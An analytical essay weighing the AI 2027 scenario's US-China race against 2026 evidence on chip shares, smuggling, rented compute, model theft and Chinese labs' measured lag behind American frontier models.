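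By a rough calculation, DeepCent would need 60% of OpenBrain's new findings to keep up. Suppose a fraction s of those findings reaches DeepCent immediately, and DeepCent hasn't already made any of the same discoveries. DeepCent's rate of algorithmic progress is then its own multiplier plus s times OpenBrain's. With the August multipliers of 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain, DeepCent keeps pace if 10 + 25s = 25, so s has to be 0.6. The real figure would probably be higher, because DeepCent has fewer chips and would be slower than OpenBrain even if neither had any help from AI.

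Sixty per cent is a lot to expect from the few remaining spies. Dean counts employees as having access if they can see more than 10% of the most important recent information, so a single spy might see far less than DeepCent needs. Once the US catches that spy, s falls close to zero and the lag should grow.

The value of a secret also depends on how much AI progress comes from better methods and how much from more compute. AI 2027 assumes an even split. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that training compute accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance. The paper used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of compute, methods shared across the field and each developer's own methods. The compute used to train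 the top models had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements had made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

Secrets still matter in a race between two companies. Compute dominates those results because it grew so much, but OpenBrain has only twice as much compute as DeepCent, so a stolen method that doubled DeepCent's efficiency would cancel that advantage. Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences between developers, with some about 60 times as efficient as others, though mainly among smaller models. Some of the difference comes from better data, stronger teacher models and good engineering, which are harder to pass on in a short message. The study's data end in March 2025, only six months after the first reasoning models appeared, so they contain little evidence about the methods that matter most in the scenario.

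By October, the stolen Agent-2 is long out of date, and DeepCent's position depends mainly on the secrets it received before August and how many chips it has.

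## How limits on chips shape the race with or without a theft

DeepCent is short of chips both before and after it steals Agent-2. *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's reply to readers who thought AI 2027 had underestimated China, argues that this shortage is the main reason China never catches up. The project thought that "in the end, it all comes down to compute", even though it admired Chinese companies and researchers.

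### The argument of *Why America Wins*

The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. China would keep smuggling chips and make more of its own, but American companies were spending about four times as much on chips, and export controls had made compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

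China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. The best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on American and allied equipment. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. The project thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforced its controls well. China's plentiful electricity doesn't help much in the meantime, because the United States can probably power the chips it has.

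According to the project, the United States leads by only three to six months, despite having five times as much compute as China, because AI progress depends on how much compute a single developer can use and America's is spread over many companies. When the project was writing, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In AI 2027, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national effort, which gives DeepCent 10% of world compute. The project expected the leading American company to have 15–20%, at most twice DeepCent's share.

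Other readers had objected that China has more talent, since it has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The project replied that new methods leak between companies quickly, that America recruits researchers from all over the world, and that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of AI research, a workforce 1,000 times larger, all as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster with the same number of chips. The project concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers".

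That conclusion is too strong. A 25-fold gain is slightly less than the square root of 1,000, about 32. If speed always grew roughly with the square root of the workforce, two to four times as many researchers would make China 1.4 to 2 times as fast, enough to cancel much of OpenBrain's advantage in chips. The real gain might be smaller, because the 25-fold gain comes from better workers as well as more of them. But once AI does most of the research, human talent matters less, and the size of the workforce depends mainly on how many copies of an AI a company has the chips to run.

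### What a stolen model does for a company short of chips

Stolen weights ease a shortage of chips mainly in training, and even there DeepCent has to train Agent-2's successors on its own chips.

Stolen weights help much less with experiments. Before a large training run, researchers test possible improvements in smaller runs, and many of the ideas fail. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that AI can cut the time needed to write and debug an experiment from days to hours, but the experiment still has to wait for chips. Agent-2 already incorporates the results of OpenBrain's past experiments, but DeepCent has to run the next ones itself. Agent-2 will also help it come up with more ideas to test on the same chips.

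Some ideas are hard to test in small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that become more useful as runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that could run only small tests might reject the method. Stolen secrets would help such a company more than stolen weights, because a company that knows the method worked for OpenBrain can adopt it without running the large test.

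Every running copy of Agent-2 uses chips that could otherwise train a model or run an experiment. With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent can run at most about half as many copies, and fewer if its chips are less efficient.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies publish how they divide their compute. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 19% for serving customers. They estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. The estimate is rough, but Larsen and Dean, who helped write AI 2027, evidently still think the pace of research depends heavily on chips.

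METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of this bottleneck. It estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, while Anthropic's staff, according to O'Shei, informally reported a gain of about twelve times in their own productivity.

The two figures fit AI Futures Project's assumptions surprisingly well. If speed grows with the square root of the workforce, a twelvefold increase makes algorithmic research about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as AI 2027 assumes, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast. The match may be a coincidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a lack of good data or the work of checking results can also slow research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

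### Chip shares in 2026

China's share of compute now looks smaller than the 15% the project expected. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a larger share, about an eighth, but its figure includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services.

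Keeping a constant share is difficult because the total is growing so fast. Bogaart and colleagues write that the new computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. China's supply has to double at the same rate to keep its share.

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is unlikely to manage this. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison understates the American advantage because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. *2028* also cites an estimate that, under new restrictions on Chinese access to American compute, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

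Estimates of the gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips vary. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 76% as well as an Nvidia H100, and that Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are worth about 2.5 H100s each. That makes the newer Nvidia chips a little over three times as powerful as the 910C. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

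Huawei is nevertheless selling many chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that by the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and 600,000 of the older 910B. AI 2027 assumed that Huawei would add the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in the year to mid-2026, which looks about right. China's smaller share probably has more to do with how quickly everyone else has bought chips.

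### Smuggled and rented chips

Much of China's compute still comes from American designs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is similar to what the American company xAI had at the time, and would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Epoch AI notes that at the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

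Trade records offer some support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Anthropic mentions a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia.

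Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American cloud providers own the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, roughly 80% of the world total. Renting only 5% of that would give Chinese companies another 800,000 and increase China's total by about 40%. Estimates of China's share that count only chips inside the country could therefore be much too low.

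Rented chips would probably be more useful to China in a race without the theft. Alibaba can train its own model in a Malaysian data centre fairly openly. Running a stolen American model on hardware that an American company owns or supplies would be much riskier, because the owner might notice and the US government would be looking for it. The theft would also give the US government a strong reason to cut off Chinese customers altogether, so DeepCent could lose part of its compute after gaining Agent-2.

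The United States has recently become stricter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that in November 2026 the government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. It is too early to tell how well these measures will work. Earlier controls had many gaps, and the US House Select Committee on China has complained of weaknesses in policy and enforcement.

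*Why America Wins* assumed that enforcement would stay weak, so effective enforcement would leave DeepCent worse off than in the story. The agency responsible had a budget of only about $200 million. The project thought weak enforcement would let a slight American lead in 2027 shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strong enforcement could preserve a large lead until 2035 or later. If the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, the project expected China to be in a strong position.

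### Pooling the chips

The scenario's assumption about American companies has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. It expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world total. A share of 15–20% for the leading company in 2027 therefore seems reasonable. Google's share could be higher, since Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it also uses its chips for other products and rents them to customers.

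There is much less sign of China pooling its chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

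If China has the equivalent of at least 2 million H100s, Horinger holds no more than about 4% of them. In AI 2027, the Centralized Development Zone holds 40% of China's AI compute by the spring of 2027. A single developer could use many sites at once, so China wouldn't have to build anything as large as the fictional zone. But to match the story, the government would have to take chips from competing companies within months.

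### How quickly the gap reopens

Parrack gives a way to convert a difference in chips into a difference in research speed. If a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one and their models are equally good, it might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers to run at the same time, but some work has to be done in sequence.

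Suppose DeepCent steals a model as good as OpenBrain's and can use it immediately. If OpenBrain does research r times as fast as DeepCent with equally good models, DeepCent's lag after t months is:

lag = t × (1 − 1/r)

This holds even while OpenBrain is accelerating. DeepCent gets the same help from AI when it reaches the same level, so it follows OpenBrain's path at 1/r of the speed. The formula assumes that both companies' compute stays constant and that no more secrets leak.

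| Share of world compute held by the Chinese developer | OpenBrain's research speed relative to DeepCent's, if OpenBrain has 15–20% | Lag six months after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (two-thirds of a 15% national share) | 1.2–1.4 | 1.1–1.8 months |
| 8.3% (two-thirds of an eighth) | 1.3–1.5 | 1.5–2.1 months |
| 6.7% (two-thirds of 10%) | 1.5–1.7 | 2.0–2.5 months |
| 1% (DeepSeek's share, without pooling) | 3.9–4.5 | 4.5–4.7 months |

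On AI Futures Project's own figures, DeepCent would be one to two months behind by August. It also loses about a month getting Agent-2 to run well, which brings the lag to 1.9 to 2.5 months. The scenario's two-month lag in August is therefore plausible for a company that steals a model but has too few chips to keep up. With the lower estimates of China's share from 2026, the lag would be closer to three months.

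If China did not pool its chips, the theft would help very little by August. A company with DeepSeek's share of compute would be about four and a half months behind, even if it started level with OpenBrain and lost no time. The theft shortens DeepCent's lag by about four months in the story, so the shortage of chips would have more than cancelled that gain. The square-root rule is less reliable for such large differences in compute, but a close race clearly requires China to pool its chips as well as steal the model.

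The theft changes where DeepCent starts but not how quickly it falls behind. In the first three rows, its lag grows by 0.2 to 0.4 months every month, and it would grow at the same rate if DeepCent had started six months behind with its own model. Stolen secrets could slow that growth by sparing DeepCent some experiments. A second theft would reset the lag, which would then start growing again.

### The case for algorithms

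Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute may matter less than this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available. In AI 2027, OpenBrain prepares for training runs 100 times that size.

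Some of the progress came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better initial training than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between the two companies' models are less certain than those among the Claude models, because the companies test their models differently.

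Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A successful training run can be fairly small even if the company needed an enormous amount of compute to work out how to do it. Anthropic made much the same argument in May, saying that companies with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Kaplan's evidence shows that the final training run isn't the main obstacle, but it is little help in estimating how much compute the earlier research takes.

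The limit of 10^26 operations may not apply to Anthropic's best models. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, the original poster says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the phrase "most" Claude models could still exclude the largest ones. He considers a case in which Fable 5.0, one of the larger models, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods found since then would reduce that to 10^26.

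Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret this evidence because it competes with Chinese companies. Its May paper calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would weaken those competitors. The paper also says that most gains in AI capabilities have historically come from using more compute, whereas Kaplan's December statement emphasizes algorithms. Both claims can be true if they refer to different periods, but each suited the policy Anthropic was promoting at the time. In December, the company wanted regulation to consider more than the size of training runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), also supported lowering the regulatory threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

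The December figures are still fairly credible, because publishing them worked against Anthropic's interests. It revealed to competitors how little compute Anthropic had needed, and it weakened the company's earlier case that a shortage of chips would hold China back. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since it believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

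If Kaplan is right, China already has enough chips to train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. At this rate, the Horinger data centre could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks if its owner turned away its other customers. In Nesov's example, a company there would need about 15 weeks to train Fable 5.0 with the older methods and five with the newer ones. Stealing the weights would save the company that training time once, while stealing the newer methods would save it ten weeks on this model and more time on later ones.

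## How close Chinese labs have come by their own work

If China has enough chips to train models comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models, its companies may be able to stay fairly close to the frontier without stealing anything. In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind after the theft. Estimates of how far behind real Chinese models are in 2026 range from about one to eight months, and most fall between four and eight.

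### Lags on Epoch AI's index

Chinese labs have trailed US labs by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

The lag can change quickly. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 in January 2025, between the scores of two OpenAI models released one and four months earlier. In July a Qwen3 model from Alibaba scored 145, which American models had reached about four months earlier. The best Chinese score then stopped rising. New models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored about 145 between September and December, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154. By December the lag had doubled to about eight months. Each score could be off by a few points, but the American gain was much larger than this error.

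For 2026, Epoch AI has published a slightly different comparison, between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Since January, they have been an average of four months behind, or eight points on the index, according to Epoch AI. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, so the leading models have probably been improving faster in 2026. A four-month lag now may represent as large a difference in ability as a seven-month lag did in 2025.

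### Tests by the US and British governments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but still behind the American ones (CAISI 2025). Its later reports also estimate the lag in months.

CAISI adapts a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

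p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, then checked when an American model first had the same ability as the Chinese one. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months.

The two sets of results differ mainly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro does about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on well-known public tests but much worse on two tests that CAISI withheld from developers or that few outsiders have seen.

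| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public, graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public, competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek didn't have to do.

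The next strong Chinese model came closer to the leading US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking tests it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two later versions of Opus, but it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

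Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a smaller gap in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the best open models through most of 2025.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), it was the largest open-weight model to date. Many shared the view in the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional belief that China was six to eight months behind.

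Independent rankings gave them some reason to think so. The researcher Nathan Lambert reported in his newsletter Interconnects that K3 came second on an index by the testing company Vals AI and third on one by Artificial Analysis. It also came first in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the visible part of websites, where people choose the result they prefer. The Decoder gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

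K3 did much worse on other tests. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's software, K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average.

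Moonshot said its K3 model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or multi-step tasks. None of the 35 test hacking, long documents or serious mathematics.

The lag depends heavily on which index one uses. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on scaling01's preliminary estimate of its Epoch score, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Multi-step tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each benchmark. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's index as a better guide to general ability. General ability is probably more relevant here, because AI 2027 is about AI that can do research.

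People who tried to combine all this evidence also disagreed. Lambert thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. He also reported AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's initial training on large amounts of text was about eight months behind. The later training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, seemed closer to the frontier.

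### How long each generation takes to copy

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides recent AI into three eras: early chatbots, reasoning models, and agents, which carry out long tasks with a computer. For each era, it measures how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model on several benchmarks popular at the time.

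Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with every era. In the first era, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

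The evidence for a steady halving is weak. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and six months is only about 30% less than 8.5 months. Meta, an American company, made the open model that caught up in the first era, so the trend doesn't only reflect Chinese progress. Labs also release better models after each era begins. For example, GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2 a week after Anthropic had released Fable 5.

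| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by the developer | 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public and private tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Public and private tests | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks for agents | 4.8 and 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
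| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Estimated score on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 | Judgement | 3–5 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 | Judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |

### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmark scores overstate the ability of models whose developers prepare for the tests. A company no longer needs to train on the actual questions, because it can build thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble them. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. Moonshot also ran every benchmark with K3 at maximum effort, and thezvi thinks these runs typically used far more text than similar tests of the American models.

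Some widely reported figures give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3%.

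These percentages are hard to interpret because no model can score above 100% on most benchmarks. As the leading models approach the maximum, other models' scores get closer to theirs even if the difference in ability stays the same. V4 Pro was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science and 34 behind on PortBench.

The measured lag also depends on release dates, because it grows by a day every day until the country behind releases a better model, and then drops. Estimates made just after a Chinese release, when interest is greatest, are therefore lower than the average over the year. K3 came out a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Fable 5, so it didn't benefit from coming out just before a new American model. But its American rivals may already have had better unreleased models.

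American companies have long waited months to release finished models. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Mythos, the larger model related to Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it had the model for 114 days before Fable 5 came out. These delays make Chinese labs' measured lag too small, but they don't explain why it has shrunk since 2023, when the delays were at least as long.

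### What a lag of months implies

Theft of frontier weights by China does not appear to have contributed to this progress, and no confirmed case was public as of December 2025. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, testified to the House Select Committee on China at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) attributes China's small lag to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, distillation and "other factors", but does not list stolen weights.

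The Chinese models' progress can be explained without a theft. A company with stolen Mythos weights would presumably have done better at mathematics and hacking than Moonshot did with K3. A secret theft is still possible. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights, so American companies could look for signs that a published model was a copy of their own, but they couldn't detect a stolen model that a Chinese company used only internally, for instance to produce training data.

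Without a known theft, China is about as far behind as AI 2027 predicted it would be in mid-2026. This supports the scenario's starting point and shows that Chinese companies can remain serious competitors through their own work, but not that they could get within two months of the US. To make the race as close as it is in the scenario, they would have to cut their current lag by about two-thirds while AI was speeding up American research.

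### Chinese inventions

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines how companies with a tenth of their competitors' compute can keep up. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Chinese companies could keep up by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or learning from the outputs of American models.

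Chinese companies have invented useful methods, including two from DeepSeek that the essay mentions. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the information a model stores about earlier text as it writes, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning by removing the second model, often as large as the first, that older methods used to predict how good an answer would be. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer with a reward r gets the score (r − m) / s, where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely.

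Moonshot has continued in this direction with K3, which it says is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, its model from July 2025. It attributes the gain to better training methods, more selective use of the network and two design changes. K3 contains 896 small networks called experts and uses only 16 of them at a time. Interconnects traces one of the design changes to academic work from late 2024.

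A shortage of chips can encourage this kind of work. Companies with few chips have more to gain from a risky idea that saves compute, while a company planning a very large training run may prefer methods it knows will work. Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research than to American, largely out of necessity. He also notes that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022.

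Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will out-invent the leaders, partly because companies with more chips can test more ideas. American companies also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size.

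The history is persuasive, but it covers a period when few Chinese companies were near the frontier. A better reason for doubt is that American companies can use Chinese inventions too. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and designs related to the one in K3 already appear in American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Even if Moonshot kept its methods secret and American companies made no progress, Moonshot would need two or three gains of 2.5 times each to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

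### Re-creating American advances

Repeating an advance is often easier than making it. Researchers change jobs, gossip and work backwards from whatever a company publishes. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because other companies can then commit people and chips to it. The essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed after one runner had shown it could be done.

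A small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although they had little public information. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and some used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, and its very rough guess for o1 is ten times that.

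Epoch AI thinks imitation isn't enough to catch up either. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so imitation evidently hasn't let them skip most of the research. American companies can also copy Chinese ones, especially when the Chinese models are open.

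If a Chinese company learned only from released models, took a month or more to work out the methods and needed another three months for training, it would be at least four months behind on each new advance. That is close to the smallest lags on Epoch's index. A two-month lag would therefore be hard to reach through lawful imitation alone, unless training runs became much shorter. A company could do better by having the same idea independently or by learning about it before the release, as DeepCent does in the scenario through its spies.

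But Chinese companies can stay a constant time behind the leader without closing the compute gap. If the cost of matching a model falls fourfold a year, as Ord estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford to match the leader's model after 20 months (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years). Chinese companies take about six months to match it, in which time the cost only halves, so they must be making up the remaining factor of five in other ways.

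Copied methods and distillation probably each account for some of that. Another reason may be that Chinese companies can spend more of their compute on training because, as Lambert points out, they have had fewer customers to serve. This advantage shrinks as their models become popular. Moonshot, for example, had to stop accepting new subscribers after it released K3.

Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 casts doubt on the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. thezvi agrees that Moonshot is innovating but thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed.

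### Whether the gap is closing

Not long before April 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap between Chinese and US labs might be widening. The best Chinese scores on Epoch's index had barely changed in the second half of 2025, and the strong Chinese releases of summer 2026 had not yet come out. In June, Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's best public coding models.

The lag in months has mostly shrunk since then, but the gap in ability may not have. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's score on Epoch's index is rising by 25 points a year, Z.ai's by 16, OpenAI's by 14 and Moonshot's by nearly 14. Z.ai is therefore catching up with OpenAI while falling further behind Anthropic. Anthropic's figure includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview, but without that model it is 18, which is still higher than Z.ai's.

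The size of the gap also depends on the length of the tasks. AISI found the gap narrowing on short hacking tasks. On the long network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse than an American model released seven months before it. Long tasks are more relevant to the scenario because they are closer to the work of an AI researcher.

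Forecasts disagree for the same reasons. If the Artificial Analysis trends continued, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027, and the best Chinese models would pass the best American ones late that year. On Epoch's index, scaling01 found no date at which China would catch up. scaling01 forecasts that China will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The individual trends for Z.ai and Moonshot both point to late December 2026.

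In July thezvi also expected open models to match Mythos Preview within a few months. If the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe continued, matching the first model of the next era would take about two and a half to three months.

All of these forecasts extrapolate from past trends, which could soon change for two reasons. The American crackdown of November 2026 could slow China down, and AI could speed up research most at the companies with the best models and the most chips to run them on. Epoch AI expects this speedup to become a significant advantage in the next few years and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years in any case.

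### Whether Beijing is in the same race

In AI 2027, China's leader commits the country to the race for superintelligence and merges its AI companies. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. They want AI used throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals and government offices, and they want China to make its own chips. Chan describes China as running several races at once, for efficient models, widespread use, and AI in physical machines such as robots and cars.

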